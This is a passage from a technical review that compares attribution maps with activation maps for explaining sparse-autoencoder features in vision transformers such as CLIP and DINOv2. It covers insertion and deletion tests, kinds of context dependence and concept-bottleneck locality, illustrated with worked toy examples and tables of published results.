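More than one mask may also work for the same image. Repeating the optimization for a small vision transformer with different random starts produced masks for the class probability that overlapped by 0.62 on average (shared area divided by combined area). Masks from a vision transformer and a convolutional network for the same images overlapped by only 0.13, so most of the difference between their masks comes from the models rather than from chance.

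SEAMS is slow compared with gradient methods. The standard setting of 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per image on one graphics card. A reduced version with 50 steps took about 5 seconds, which is still slow for explaining thousands of features.

### A feature with redundant evidence

Suppose that a feature detects cats and that an image shows a cat in each of two patches. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of evidence in the patches, and let the activation be

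F = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Both inputs are 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Either cat alone would activate the feature fully. Shrikumar and colleagues use an equivalent small network to show where gradients and deletion fail. The methods give these scores:

- **Gradient:** the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, and F is flat above 1, so both scores are 0. Gradient times input is also 0 for both.
- **Single deletion:** removing one cat leaves the other, and F stays at 1. Both scores are 0.
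- **Integrated Gradients:** at fraction α of the path, F is min(1, 2α). The gradient is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each input gets 0.5.
- **Shapley values:** the cat that appears first raises F from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.
- **RISE:** whenever one of the cats is visible, F is 1, so both scores are 1. If every patch is visible half of the time, an empty third patch scores 0.75.
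- **Preservation mask:** one cat is enough, so the result can be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

All these scores are correct, but they mean different things:

| Method | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | A slight change in either cat would not alter the activation |
| Single deletion | 0 | 0 | Neither cat is necessary while the other is there |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | As the whole image fades in, the cats contribute equally to the rise |
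| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Averaged over all orders, each cat adds half of the activation |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | With either cat visible, the average activation is 1 |
| Preservation mask | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | One cat is enough |

A researcher who saw only the zeros might conclude that the feature has nothing to do with cats. Given only the scores of 0.5, they might expect the activation to halve if one cat disappeared, although it would not change. The basic rule of LRP also gives zeros, because the network computes F as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The ReLU outputs zero here, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1.

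The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose we use a blurred picture that leaves half of the evidence in each patch. The feature is then fully active on the baseline, so there is no difference to share out, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give 0 and 0.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller input, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire score of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. They call the preference for one of these results somewhat subjective. But if a feature fires only when two objects are present, a map that leaves out one of them would be a poor guide to the feature's meaning.

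### Concept Relevance Propagation

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) used LRP to study the channels of convolutional networks before researchers applied attribution to SAE features in vision. Its starting point was that a class heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what the model recognized there. For a bird classifier, the heatmaps almost always pointed to the head or upper body, whatever the species.

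Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts LRP from a class score and stops at a chosen layer. There it keeps the relevance of one channel c, sets the relevance of all the others to zero and continues to the input:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × δ_jc × R_j

The factor δ_jc is 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. The resulting map shows which pixels supported the class through that channel. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the maps for channels that detect black eyes and a red spot highlighted the bird's head, and the maps for two channels that detect dots highlighted its body. Summing each map gives the channel's total contribution to the class.

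CRP starts from the class score and credits a channel only for its contribution to that score, so a channel that fires strongly but has no effect on the class gets an empty map. The procedure Han and colleagues use for SAE features starts from the feature's activation, so their map shows what made the feature fire whether or not the model uses it. Kim and colleagues criticize CRP for depending on class scores and giving a separate view for each class. This dependence is a practical obstacle for models such as CLIP, which have no fixed list of classes.

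Achtibat and colleagues also changed how to choose the example images. The usual method, activation maximization, takes the images where a channel's activation is highest, either at its peak or summed over all positions. The sum favours images that show the concept in many places. The peak favours images with one strong instance, which can be harder to interpret because only a small region shows it. Their alternative, Relevance Maximization, ranks images by the channel's relevance for a prediction:

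T(u) = Σ_i R_i(u | θ) or T(u) = max_i R_i(u | θ)

The index i runs over the positions of the channel, and θ stands for the chosen class and other conditions. A channel can therefore have several sets of examples, one for each class. For instance, one group of channels responds to buttons, and the model appears to use the type of button to help tell a laptop keyboard from a typewriter or a remote control.

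The two rankings differ because the same activation can affect the output differently in different images, depending on the layers after the channel. If only a linear classifier follows, the relevance of a feature at a token is its activation times a fixed weight. Fel and colleagues average this product over a dataset to measure how important each SAE feature of DINOv2 is for a task. For a class with a positive weight, ranking images by this product gives the same order as ranking them by activation. Relevance Maximization can add information only if nonlinear layers follow the feature.

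Choosing examples by their relevance to one class can also hide other things a feature responds to. The channel for black eyes fires on cats and dogs as well as birds, but examples chosen for their relevance to a bird class would show only its use for birds. Activation is better for finding everything a feature responds to, while relevance shows what the model uses the feature for in a given prediction.

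Later methods use parts of CRP. AttnLRP extends relevance scores for internal units to transformers. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, it identified a neuron for cold temperatures that contributed to the answer that ice bears live in the "Arctic". When researchers switched off this neuron and amplified one for sweets, the model answered that the bears live in a candy store. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* (LXT), the software library for AttnLRP, recommends combining the relevance of internal units with activation maximization to label neurons or SAE features in language models.

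Kim and colleagues use relevance to choose examples in vision. They pick one token from each image, with probability proportional to its contribution to the model's output, and collect 50,000 tokens per layer along with their receptive fields. This keeps plain sky and grass from dominating the collection, but it would also make features that fire on such patches harder to find, unless the output depends on those patches.

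## Tests of attribution against activation maps

When an attribution map and an activation map highlight different parts of an image, researchers cannot tell by looking which parts the feature depends on. A map that highlights a recognizable object is more convincing, even if the feature does not depend on that object. Researchers therefore test a map by showing or hiding the patches it ranks highest and measuring how the activation changes.

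### Insertion and deletion

An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the original patches one at a time, starting with the most important. After each step, the model processes the partial image and the researcher records the feature's activation. A deletion test starts with the full image and blanks out patches in the same order. If the ranking is good, the activation rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion.

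The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes each test in one number. Let N be the number of patches and y_k the activation after k steps, divided by the activation on the full image. If straight lines join the points, then

AUC = (1/N) Σ_k (y_{k−1} + y_k)/2

where k runs from 1 to N. A high AUC is good for insertion and a low one is good for deletion. Without the division, features with large activations would dominate an average over many features. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) normalizes its curves for a similar reason, because raw curves from models with differently calibrated outputs are not comparable.

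In the four-patch example, all the evidence is in patch A, but the feature fires most strongly at token D. Suppose that the attention weights stay fixed and that we measure the activation at D. Attribution ranks A first. The activation map ranks D first and cannot order A, B and C, which have equal activations, so the table averages over their possible orders:

| Ranking | 0 patches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Insertion AUC |
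|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Random | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Activation map | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.375 |

The activation map does worse than chance here, because it always spends its first step on a patch without evidence.

### The comparison on CLIP features

Han and colleagues ran the insertion test on SAE features of CLIP's ViT-L/14. They trained a separate Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. They then made five rankings of each test image's patches, one by the feature's activation at each patch and the other four by the patch's attribution according to AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient.

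They published curves for layers 9, 16 and 22. Attribution restored the activation faster than the activation ranking did, and AttnLRP did best. Features that fire at their evidence also gained, but only modestly. Another paper by the same three researchers, Kim and colleagues, uses the same model and SAE set-up and reports much the same result more cautiously. In that paper, attribution "generally outperforms" activation ranking, and Integrated Gradients comes close behind AttnLRP.

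Both papers give the results only as curves, without AUC values or the number of images and features tested. The direction of the result is clear, but readers can't tell how large the average advantage is or whether the gap between AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients is larger than the variation between features.

The activation ranking is also a weak baseline. A sparse feature is off at most patches, and the ranking can't order these because they all tie at zero. For a feature that fires only on the class token, every patch ties and the order is arbitrary. A fairer baseline would spread each activation to the neighbouring patches. In the aircraft classifier, much of the evidence lay just around the firing patch, so this simple change might narrow the gap between the activation ranking and attribution.

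A random order would be a useful control as well. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, which have had many of their weights removed, reports how much each attribution map improves on a random order for the same image. For the unpruned model's class scores, the insertion AUC was on average 0.20 higher with attribution maps than with random maps, over 2,000 images. Some pruned models improved more on the random order than the unpruned model did, but scored lower than it when the AUC was divided by the model's confidence in its prediction.

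AttnLRP's lead may not extend to other tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested how well attribution traces concepts from one layer to the next in ResNet-50, and Integrated Gradients beat the alternatives, including a form of LRP. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each image one by one and measured a vision transformer's class score. Each method's result was the AUC for removing the least important patches first minus the AUC for removing the most important first, so higher is better. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.340, while two methods related to Grad-CAM scored 0.369 and 0.382. The method that scored 0.382 was introduced in the same paper, and the paper's version of LRP may differ from AttnLRP.

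### The missing deletion results

Han and colleagues write in their abstract that attribution "more effectively recovers or suppresses feature activations" than activation ranking. Their insertion test supports the claim about recovery, but their experiments don't support the claim about suppression. In the deletion test, which measures suppression, the two methods tied because deleting the patches chosen by either one turned the feature off immediately. They left the deletion results out of the paper.

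The tie also bears on Han and colleagues' argument that the patch where a feature fires often merely accompanies the real cause, because deleting the patches with the highest activations also turned the feature off. These patches may matter, either because they contain evidence or because they direct attention to it. Alternatively, the features may be so fragile that blanking out almost any patch would turn them off. Deleting random patches would help to decide between these explanations.

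A small change to the four-patch example produces such a tie. Suppose that blanking out D makes its token attend equally to all four patches, and that the feature's threshold is 1 instead of 0.5. On the full image, the activation is 3 − 1 = 2. Deleting A removes all the evidence, so the feature turns off. Deleting D also turns it off, because the mixed evidence falls from 3 to 1, which is not above the threshold. The deletion test therefore cannot separate the two maps, although only A contains evidence. The insertion test still can. Attribution ranks A first and D second, so it restores the activation with two patches, while the activation map needs three on average.

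Without a deletion test, we know only whether the top patches are enough to activate the feature, which is why Kim and colleagues describe insertion as a proxy for sufficiency. In the example with two cats, where either cat fully activates the feature, a map that marks one cat gets the same insertion score as a map that marks both. Deletion would distinguish the two maps, because the activation would stay at its full value until deletion had removed both cats. The insertion results therefore do not show that attribution finds all of a feature's evidence.

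### What a blank image does to the score

After ten insertion steps on an image of 256 patches, 96% of the image is still blank. The activation on such an image may be weak evidence about the original, as with KernelSHAP's nearly empty masks.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the tests depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. They compared more than 15 attribution methods for class scores of a ResNet-50, filling the hidden pixels with noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels and other replacements. Under deletion, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filling. They found the same instability in a vision transformer.

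Even in a linear model, the ranking of pixels by importance can depend on how the test alters them. Suppose the output is the sum of w_i x_i, with w₁ = 1 and x₁ = 5 for pixel 1, and w₂ = 2 and x₂ = 1 for pixel 2. Setting each pixel to zero in turn lowers the output by 5 and 2, so pixel 1 ranks as more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each instead changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so pixel 2 ranks as more important. Picard and colleagues prove that, for the linear model, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the best methods when the test sets pixels to zero, while the plain gradient is best when the test adds noise. A test can therefore favour the attribution method that shares its assumption about missing pixels.

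Insertion gave more stable rankings across 11 fillings, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from ordinary ones, as measured by the model's own representations. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal. They suggest that insertion gives high scores to maps that bring the image back to normal in as few steps as possible. The model also confidently predicted some class for blank images made with most of the fillings, so these images were not neutral.

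The CLIP result could therefore have another explanation. Attribution may select patches that form part of an object, and a partial object may be closer to a normal input for the model than scattered pieces of background. Many features might then recover faster, whether or not the patches contain the evidence specific to those features. A check would be to insert patches in the order given by a different feature's attribution in the same image. If that order worked nearly as well, the test would mostly be measuring how close the image is to a normal input.

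*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, notes that insertion and deletion tests often rank methods differently, and that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore serious methods on existing measures. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) concludes from earlier criticism that such tests are too unreliable to rank attribution methods, but it also cites work in which several methods beat a random baseline on pictures of objects after correction for multiple comparisons. The CLIP result is therefore stronger evidence that attribution beats activation ranking, where the gap is large, than that AttnLRP beats Integrated Gradients.

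### Earlier comparisons in prototype networks

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison on SAE features in another vision transformer. The closest independent evidence comes from prototype networks, which are mostly convolutional. ProtoPNet, the best known of these, compares each position of its last grid with learned reference vectors called prototypes, and classifies the image from the highest similarities. To show what a prototype responds to, it enlarges that prototype's grid of similarities, which is effectively an activation map, and lays it over the image.

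In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) proposed tracing the highest similarity back to the pixels with LRP instead, a method they called Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). Han and colleagues later did the same for SAE features. Gautam and colleagues tested PRP on 50 pictures of stop signs by inserting pixels into a random image. The similarity rose faster with PRP's ranking of the pixels than with the activation map's. They also tested a random order, which showed that two of the ten prototypes responded strongly even to random images, so no ranking of pixels could explain much about them.

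In another experiment, which needed no blank or random images, they added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training set, and the network learned to rely on it. In the activation maps, two of the ten prototypes appeared to respond to the square. Removing these two lowered accuracy on stop signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%, which seemed to confirm the maps. But after they retrained only the last layer, accuracy on these signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on stop signs without the square stayed at 38.2%. The remaining prototypes must therefore have carried information about the square that their activation maps did not show.

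Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran a deletion test on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They deleted at most 2% of the pixels, to keep the images close to normal, and measured the similarity at the position where it had originally been highest. Besides PRP, they tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, multiplied by the input. The table converts their scores for test images into the average percentage of the similarity that remained, so lower is better:

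| Network and images | Activation map | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 74.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 71.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 88.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 95.0 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 90.5 | 84.0 | 71.0 |

Both attribution methods beat the activation map in every row. The gap is smallest for the cropped pictures, where the bird fills more of the image, so even a poor map is likely to hit it. For ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels chosen by the activation map had almost no effect.

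The activation map lay almost entirely on the background for 51.9% of the test patches that ProtoTree matched to a prototype, compared with only 0.5% for the PRP map. A map that falls on the bird isn't necessarily accurate, since a method that simply highlighted objects would do the same. But together with the deletion results, this difference suggests that the network's apparent reliance on backgrounds was mostly an error of the activation map.

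Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the activation map on its own, without comparing it to an attribution method. They drew a box around the top 10% of the map and searched for small changes to the pixels outside it that would lower the prototype's activation. If the box had contained all the evidence, no such change could have worked, but in one example the activation fell by 75%. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable of four networks on most of their measures. Because they searched for the most damaging change, the result shows that pixels outside the box can matter but not how much they matter in ordinary images.

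These studies come from different groups and use different tests, but they all favor attribution over activation maps. Their activation maps go wrong because each grid position has a receptive field much larger than the square it covers on the enlarged map, which is a somewhat different reason than in a transformer. The results therefore support tracing an activation back to the pixels in general, but we can't use them to estimate how large the benefit is in a transformer.

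### How many features are non-localized

The choice of map matters more when more features fire at locations away from their evidence. In a manual review, Han and colleagues found few such features before layer 9 and a peak of about 14 in 100 at layer 22. Their chart covers seven layers between 5 and 22, and the lowest count is 1.

If the 100 features in each layer were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 22% for a count of 14 and about 0.2% to 5% for a count of 1. Sampling variation is therefore unlikely to explain the increase from the lowest count to the highest, but it could easily explain a difference between 14 and 10.

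The sample may not have been random. The paper describes the features as the first 100, while Han and colleagues call them the "first 100 random" features on their poster. In a Matryoshka SAE, the earliest features are likely to be more general than later ones, so the share could be higher or lower among the thousands of later features, such as "Despair" (feature 6,824).

The labels are uncertain too. Han and colleagues acknowledge that judging by eye is subjective, and they report no measure of agreement between raters. They took the attribution as correct, so the count is not independent evidence that activation maps mislead.

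The count also combines class-token features, which have no patch to highlight, with features like "Despair", whose brightest patch is misleading. All the cases before layer 9 were class-token features, and such features also exist at layer 22. The share of layer 22 features whose brightest patch is misleading may therefore be lower than 14%.

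## Kinds of context dependence

A feature is context-dependent if its activation at one position depends on image content at other positions. The table defines four forms that this dependence can take, and their attribution maps may look much the same. In the formulas, x_q is the amount of relevant content in patch q, N is the number of patches, and M is the largest amount of the object in any single patch.

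| Kind | The feature fires at token p if | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced evidence | one thing is present at another patch q | x_q |
| Required co-occurrence | two things are present together | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| Firing off the object | the object is in the image but not at p | ReLU(M − 2x_p) |
| Whole-image summary | a property is widespread in the image | (1/N) Σ_q x_q |

A feature can belong to more than one kind. Han et al. and Kim et al. based their names for several CLIP features on what attribution highlighted in a few images, and neither paper reports an experiment that distinguishes these kinds. The names are therefore hypotheses, but each predicts how the activation should change when someone alters the image.

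### Displaced evidence

"Knight Armor" (feature 69 of layer 20) looks like a simple case. Its attribution falls on the metal of the armour, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature detects the armour and not the setting. If they are right, the feature should still fire when the same armour stands against an unrelated background, and should turn off when cloth replaces the metal in an otherwise unchanged scene.

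Han and colleagues had earlier listed "knight in armour" among highly abstract, often compositional concepts, which suggests that the feature fires only when an image shows a person as well as the metal. A photograph of an empty suit of armour in a museum would help to test this, because a detector of armour textures should fire on it and a feature for people in armour should not.

Changing the background can also change the token where the feature peaks, so this test should measure the activation summed over all tokens. If the peak moves but the sum stays about the same, the armour is enough to activate the feature, whereas a drop in the sum means the setting matters too.

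### Required co-occurrence

Han and colleagues write that the "Despair" feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, and that a "roaring face" feature requires eyes and a nose because an open mouth is not enough. These claims are stronger than saying that each part contributes to the activation. Han and colleagues support them with attribution maps, but a single map cannot establish that a feature requires two things at once.

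Let x₁ be the evidence from the pills and x₂ the evidence from the face, both 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) needs both parts. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂), which described the feature with two cats, needs only one, and Integrated Gradients gave each cat 0.5. For the function that needs both, the activation at fraction α of the path is ReLU(2α − 1). It stays at 0 until α = 0.5, and after that the gradient is 1 for each part. The average gradient is again 0.5, so the pills and the face get 0.5 each whether the feature needs both or either. Shapley values do not help, because they are also 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions. Presenting each part alone does tell the functions apart:

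| Function | Integrated Gradients | Pills alone | Face alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column combines four measurements:

I = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

A positive I means the two parts together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A negative I means they partly replace each other.

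A second attribution method can sometimes help. Gradient times input gives the two parts scores of 1 and 1 for the function that needs both, and 0 and 0 for the function that needs only one. But it also gives 1 and 1 for the plain sum x₁ + x₂, where each part contributes without the other, so scores of 1 and 1 don't prove that both parts are required.

For "Despair", the test requires four versions of a picture: with pills and a frowning face, with only the pills, with only the face, and with neither. The model must still detect a frown in the edited face, which researchers could check using the activation of "Frown Face" (number 2,106), a layer 22 feature that fires on the face itself. Han and colleagues do not report this four-version comparison. In their later paper, Kim and colleagues describe the evidence for "Despair" as spilled pills and do not mention the face. The published maps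 support the claim that the pills matter, but it is still unknown whether the feature also requires a face.

Even an activation of zero for the pills alone would not show that the feature requires a face. With twice as many pills, x₁ is 2 and ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) is 1, so enough pills would activate the feature without a face. A strict requirement behaves like min(x₁, x₂), which stays at zero without a face, however many pills there are. Researchers would therefore have to vary the amount of each part as well as its presence.

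"Roaring face" involves at least three parts, the eyes, nose and mouth, each of which can be present or absent, giving eight combinations. The most informative one may be a face with a closed mouth, which is common in ordinary photographs. If eyes and a nose were enough to activate the feature, it would be a face detector and "roaring" would be the wrong word, since most pictures of an animal's face show both. Kim and colleagues name another feature "Yawning animal" (number 10,303). A yawn and a roar look much alike in a still picture, so names this specific need more support than a few highlighted images.

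### Counts and whole-image summaries

Feature 14 of layer 22, "Three", fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but the attribution highlights three circular objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature represents the number three. If so, the first two images are cases of required co-occurrence, because all three objects have to be there. The third is a case of displaced evidence, because a single printed digit is enough. The same feature can thus depend on context in different ways in different images.

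A feature for small groups would produce similar maps for the balls and the dogs. Removing one of the three objects and, separately, adding a fourth would test for the number itself. Either change should turn off a feature for exactly three.

No attribution map of the original image could show the effect of the fourth object, because that object has no pixels there to score. *What is Missing?* (2026), a paper on neurons that respond to absences, notes that ordinary attribution can show an inhibitory effect only for things that are in the image. It proposes computing attributions on inputs that contain the inhibiting thing. For "Three", this means explaining the feature on an image with four objects. The feature should be off there, so the target has to be its value before the ReLU, and the extra object should get a negative score. *What is Missing?* warns that a negative score alone is not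 proof, because attributions are noisy.

The class-token feature "Green Image", whose attribution covers green regions all over the scene, is the clearest candidate for a whole-image summary. If it averages greenness over 256 patches, hiding any one patch lowers its activation by at most 1/256 of the maximum, or 0.4%, so single-patch tests would show almost no effect anywhere. Covering the green area step by step is more informative, because an averaging feature's activation falls steadily, while a feature that needs only some green stays active until nearly all of it is covered.

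It is also unclear from the name whether the feature responds to the colour green or to plants, which make up much of the green in photographs. Testing the feature on images of a room with green walls and a forest with its colours shifted to red would distinguish the two possibilities.

### The "Elsewhere" features of DINOv2

Fel and colleagues studied which SAE features of DINOv2 matter for classification and found a striking mismatch between where a feature fires and where the evidence is. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features fired almost everywhere except on the object. They call these features "Elsewhere" concepts and show examples for rabbits, foxes and cats.

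Fel and colleagues report that the feature vanishes when the animal is removed from the image, even though the background remains. Someone who saw only the activation maps would mistake the feature for a background detector, and might conclude that the classifier recognizes rabbits by the grass around them.

They used 8,000 randomly masked copies of the image per map to find the evidence. The highest scores fell on the animal, so the feature's activation map and attribution map are nearly opposites.

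Fel and colleagues describe the pattern as a logical relation in which the object exists, but not at this token. The formula ReLU(M − 2x_p) behaves this way. Suppose an image has four patches and the object fills patch A, so that x_A = 1 and M = 1. The activation is ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 at A and 1 at the other three patches. Without the object, M is 0 and the feature is off everywhere.

The attribution for the token at B gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. A feature with displaced evidence, whose activation at B equals x_A, would produce the same map. Pasting a second object into patch B distinguishes the two, because the "Elsewhere" feature then turns off at B while the displaced-evidence feature stays at 1. The attribution map therefore supports only the claim that the object exists. The claim that it is absent from the token comes from the activation map, which is dark on the object in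 each example, so a researcher needs both maps here.

These features rank so highly partly because the classifier receives the average of all patch tokens, along with the class token. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of 256 patches. A feature with an activation of 1 on the rabbit averages 0.16, while an "Elsewhere" feature with the same activation on the other 216 patches averages 0.84. With equal classifier weights, the "Elsewhere" feature contributes more than five times as much.

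Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading class information over the background makes the model more robust to changes of viewpoint and to partial occlusion, but they do not test this. The features vanish once the object is gone, so they can help under occlusion only while enough of the object remains visible to activate them.

All the displayed evidence is qualitative. Fel and colleagues do not count how many of the 32,000 features behave this way, measure how far the activation falls without the object, or report how often the two kinds of map disagree. The examples make a good case that such features exist in DINOv2, but they only weakly support the broader conclusion that this is a fundamental strategy of vision transformers.

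### The Contextual Dependency Score

Examples cannot show how common context dependence is, and inspecting thousands of features by eye is impractical. Ro and colleagues proposed an automatic measure, the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), based on how far a feature's activation map moves when the context changes slightly. For each feature, they do the following:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most.
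2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut two crops from it, the second one patch further to the right and one patch further down.
3. Compute the feature's activation map for both crops and keep only the patches they share.
4. Scale each map so that its values add up to 1.
5. Measure the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the smallest average distance that the activation would have to travel across the grid to turn one map into the other.
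6. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid and average over the five images.

With a grid of 16 by 16 patches, the crops share a region of 15 by 15 patches, whose diagonal is 15√2, or about 21.2. If the whole activation moves three patches across and four down, it travels five patches and the score is 5/21.2 = 0.24. If only a tenth of it moves this way, the score is 0.024.

Ro and colleagues applied the score to SAE features from the last layer of three CLIP models. Most features had low scores, and there were separate peaks at higher values, so they placed a threshold for each model after the main peak:

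| Model | Threshold | Same threshold in patches | High scorers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 29% |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 15% |
| L/14, 336-pixel images | 0.13 | 4.2 | 10,445 of 32,768 | 32% |

The shares depend on the thresholds, so they do not show that B/16 has twice as much context dependence as L/14. The figure for L/14 is close to the 14% of layer 22 features that Han and colleagues classed by eye as non-localized. This is probably a coincidence, because the two studies used different SAEs and layers, and one measured movement while the other assessed whether the peak matched the attribution.

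To find out what the two groups do, Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear probes on what was left. The probes predicted the ImageNet class, the category of each pixel (segmentation) and the distance to each point in the scene (depth). Higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for the depth error:

| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
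|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| B/16 | high scorers | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| B/16 | low scorers | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| L/14 | high scorers | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| L/14 | low scorers | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| L/14, 336-pixel | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
| L/14, 336-pixel | high scorers | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
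| L/14, 336-pixel | low scorers | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low scorers cuts the segmentation score by more than a third in every model, as expected if these features describe what is at each location. The same happened in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, three other vision transformers. Removing the high scorers changes little and slightly improves classification. But there are more low scorers than high scorers, almost six times as many in L/14, and there was no comparison with random groups of the same size, so some of the drop may come from the number of features removed.

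The high scorers do contain information about the image. In the 336-pixel model, the tokens without the low scorers gave the best classification. Ro and colleagues suggest that the high scorers' information is harder for a linear probe to use when it is mixed with the rest. In the depth test, the probe also received the unedited class token, which could have supplied information about the whole scene that the edit had removed from the patches.

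### Does a stable location prove local evidence?

A low score does not show that the feature depends on local content, although Ro and colleagues interpret it that way. The two crops show almost the same picture, so the score measures only whether a small shift moves the activation. The activation can stay in place even when the evidence for it is far from where the feature fires.

An "Elsewhere" feature should get a low score even though its evidence lies entirely on the rabbit. The rabbit is in both crops, so the feature should fire on the same background patches in both. "Despair" would also score low if it kept firing on the same piece of floor. The method is best at finding features that fire on the unstable high-norm tokens, which is only one kind of context dependence.

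A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a feature detects wheels and fires equally on two wheels ten patches apart. If one response drops below the activation threshold in one crop, half of the activation appears to move ten patches. The distance is then five patches and the score is 0.24, which is above the score threshold for L/14, even though each wheel activated the feature locally. Using the five strongest images makes such cases less likely.

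The score is still useful for screening because, once the top images are known, it needs only ten forward passes per feature and no gradients. A direct test of local evidence would have to change the distant content much more. One could keep the firing patch and its neighbours, replace the rest of the image with parts of other photographs, and check whether the feature still fires.

### Do concept predictors use the right region?

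Research on concept bottleneck models has come closer to such a test. These models predict concepts that people named in advance, such as "red wing", and then predict the class from those concepts. Each name implies where the evidence should be. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input values that is enough to predict it, and ask whether the model ignores everything else.

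Their strictest test searches outside the region for the change that alters the prediction most. They used simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed places, and chose the shapes independently so that no shape gave information about another. All the networks predicted the concepts perfectly, yet changes outside the region moved the predictions by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The effect grew with depth even when the receptive field stayed the same size. Because the search allowed extreme changes, the result shows how far the predictions can be pushed but is weak evidence about ordinary images.

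For photographs, Raman and colleagues hid either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. If g_j(x) is the prediction for concept j on image x, and x₋ᵣ is the image with region r hidden, they measured the average of

|g_j(x₋ᵣ) − g_j(x)|

A model that looks in the right place should react strongly when r is the concept's own region and hardly at all otherwise. They tested four types of model on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for parts and colours, and three of them on COCO, which shows everyday objects:

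| Model | CUB, own region | CUB, other region | COCO, own region | COCO, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free version | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

For birds, it made almost no difference which region the researchers hid. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after they covered the tail, which they attribute to the model inferring the colour from the head or body. The difference was larger for everyday objects in the standard and probabilistic models. This makes sense, because a bird's head is much better evidence about its tail than a bowl is about a spoon.

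The training labels encourage this shortcut. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually give every image of a species the same concept labels, whether or not the part is visible. A model that recognizes the species can therefore predict all the concepts without detecting any of them. The shared labels agree with the annotations of individual images in only about 82% of cases.

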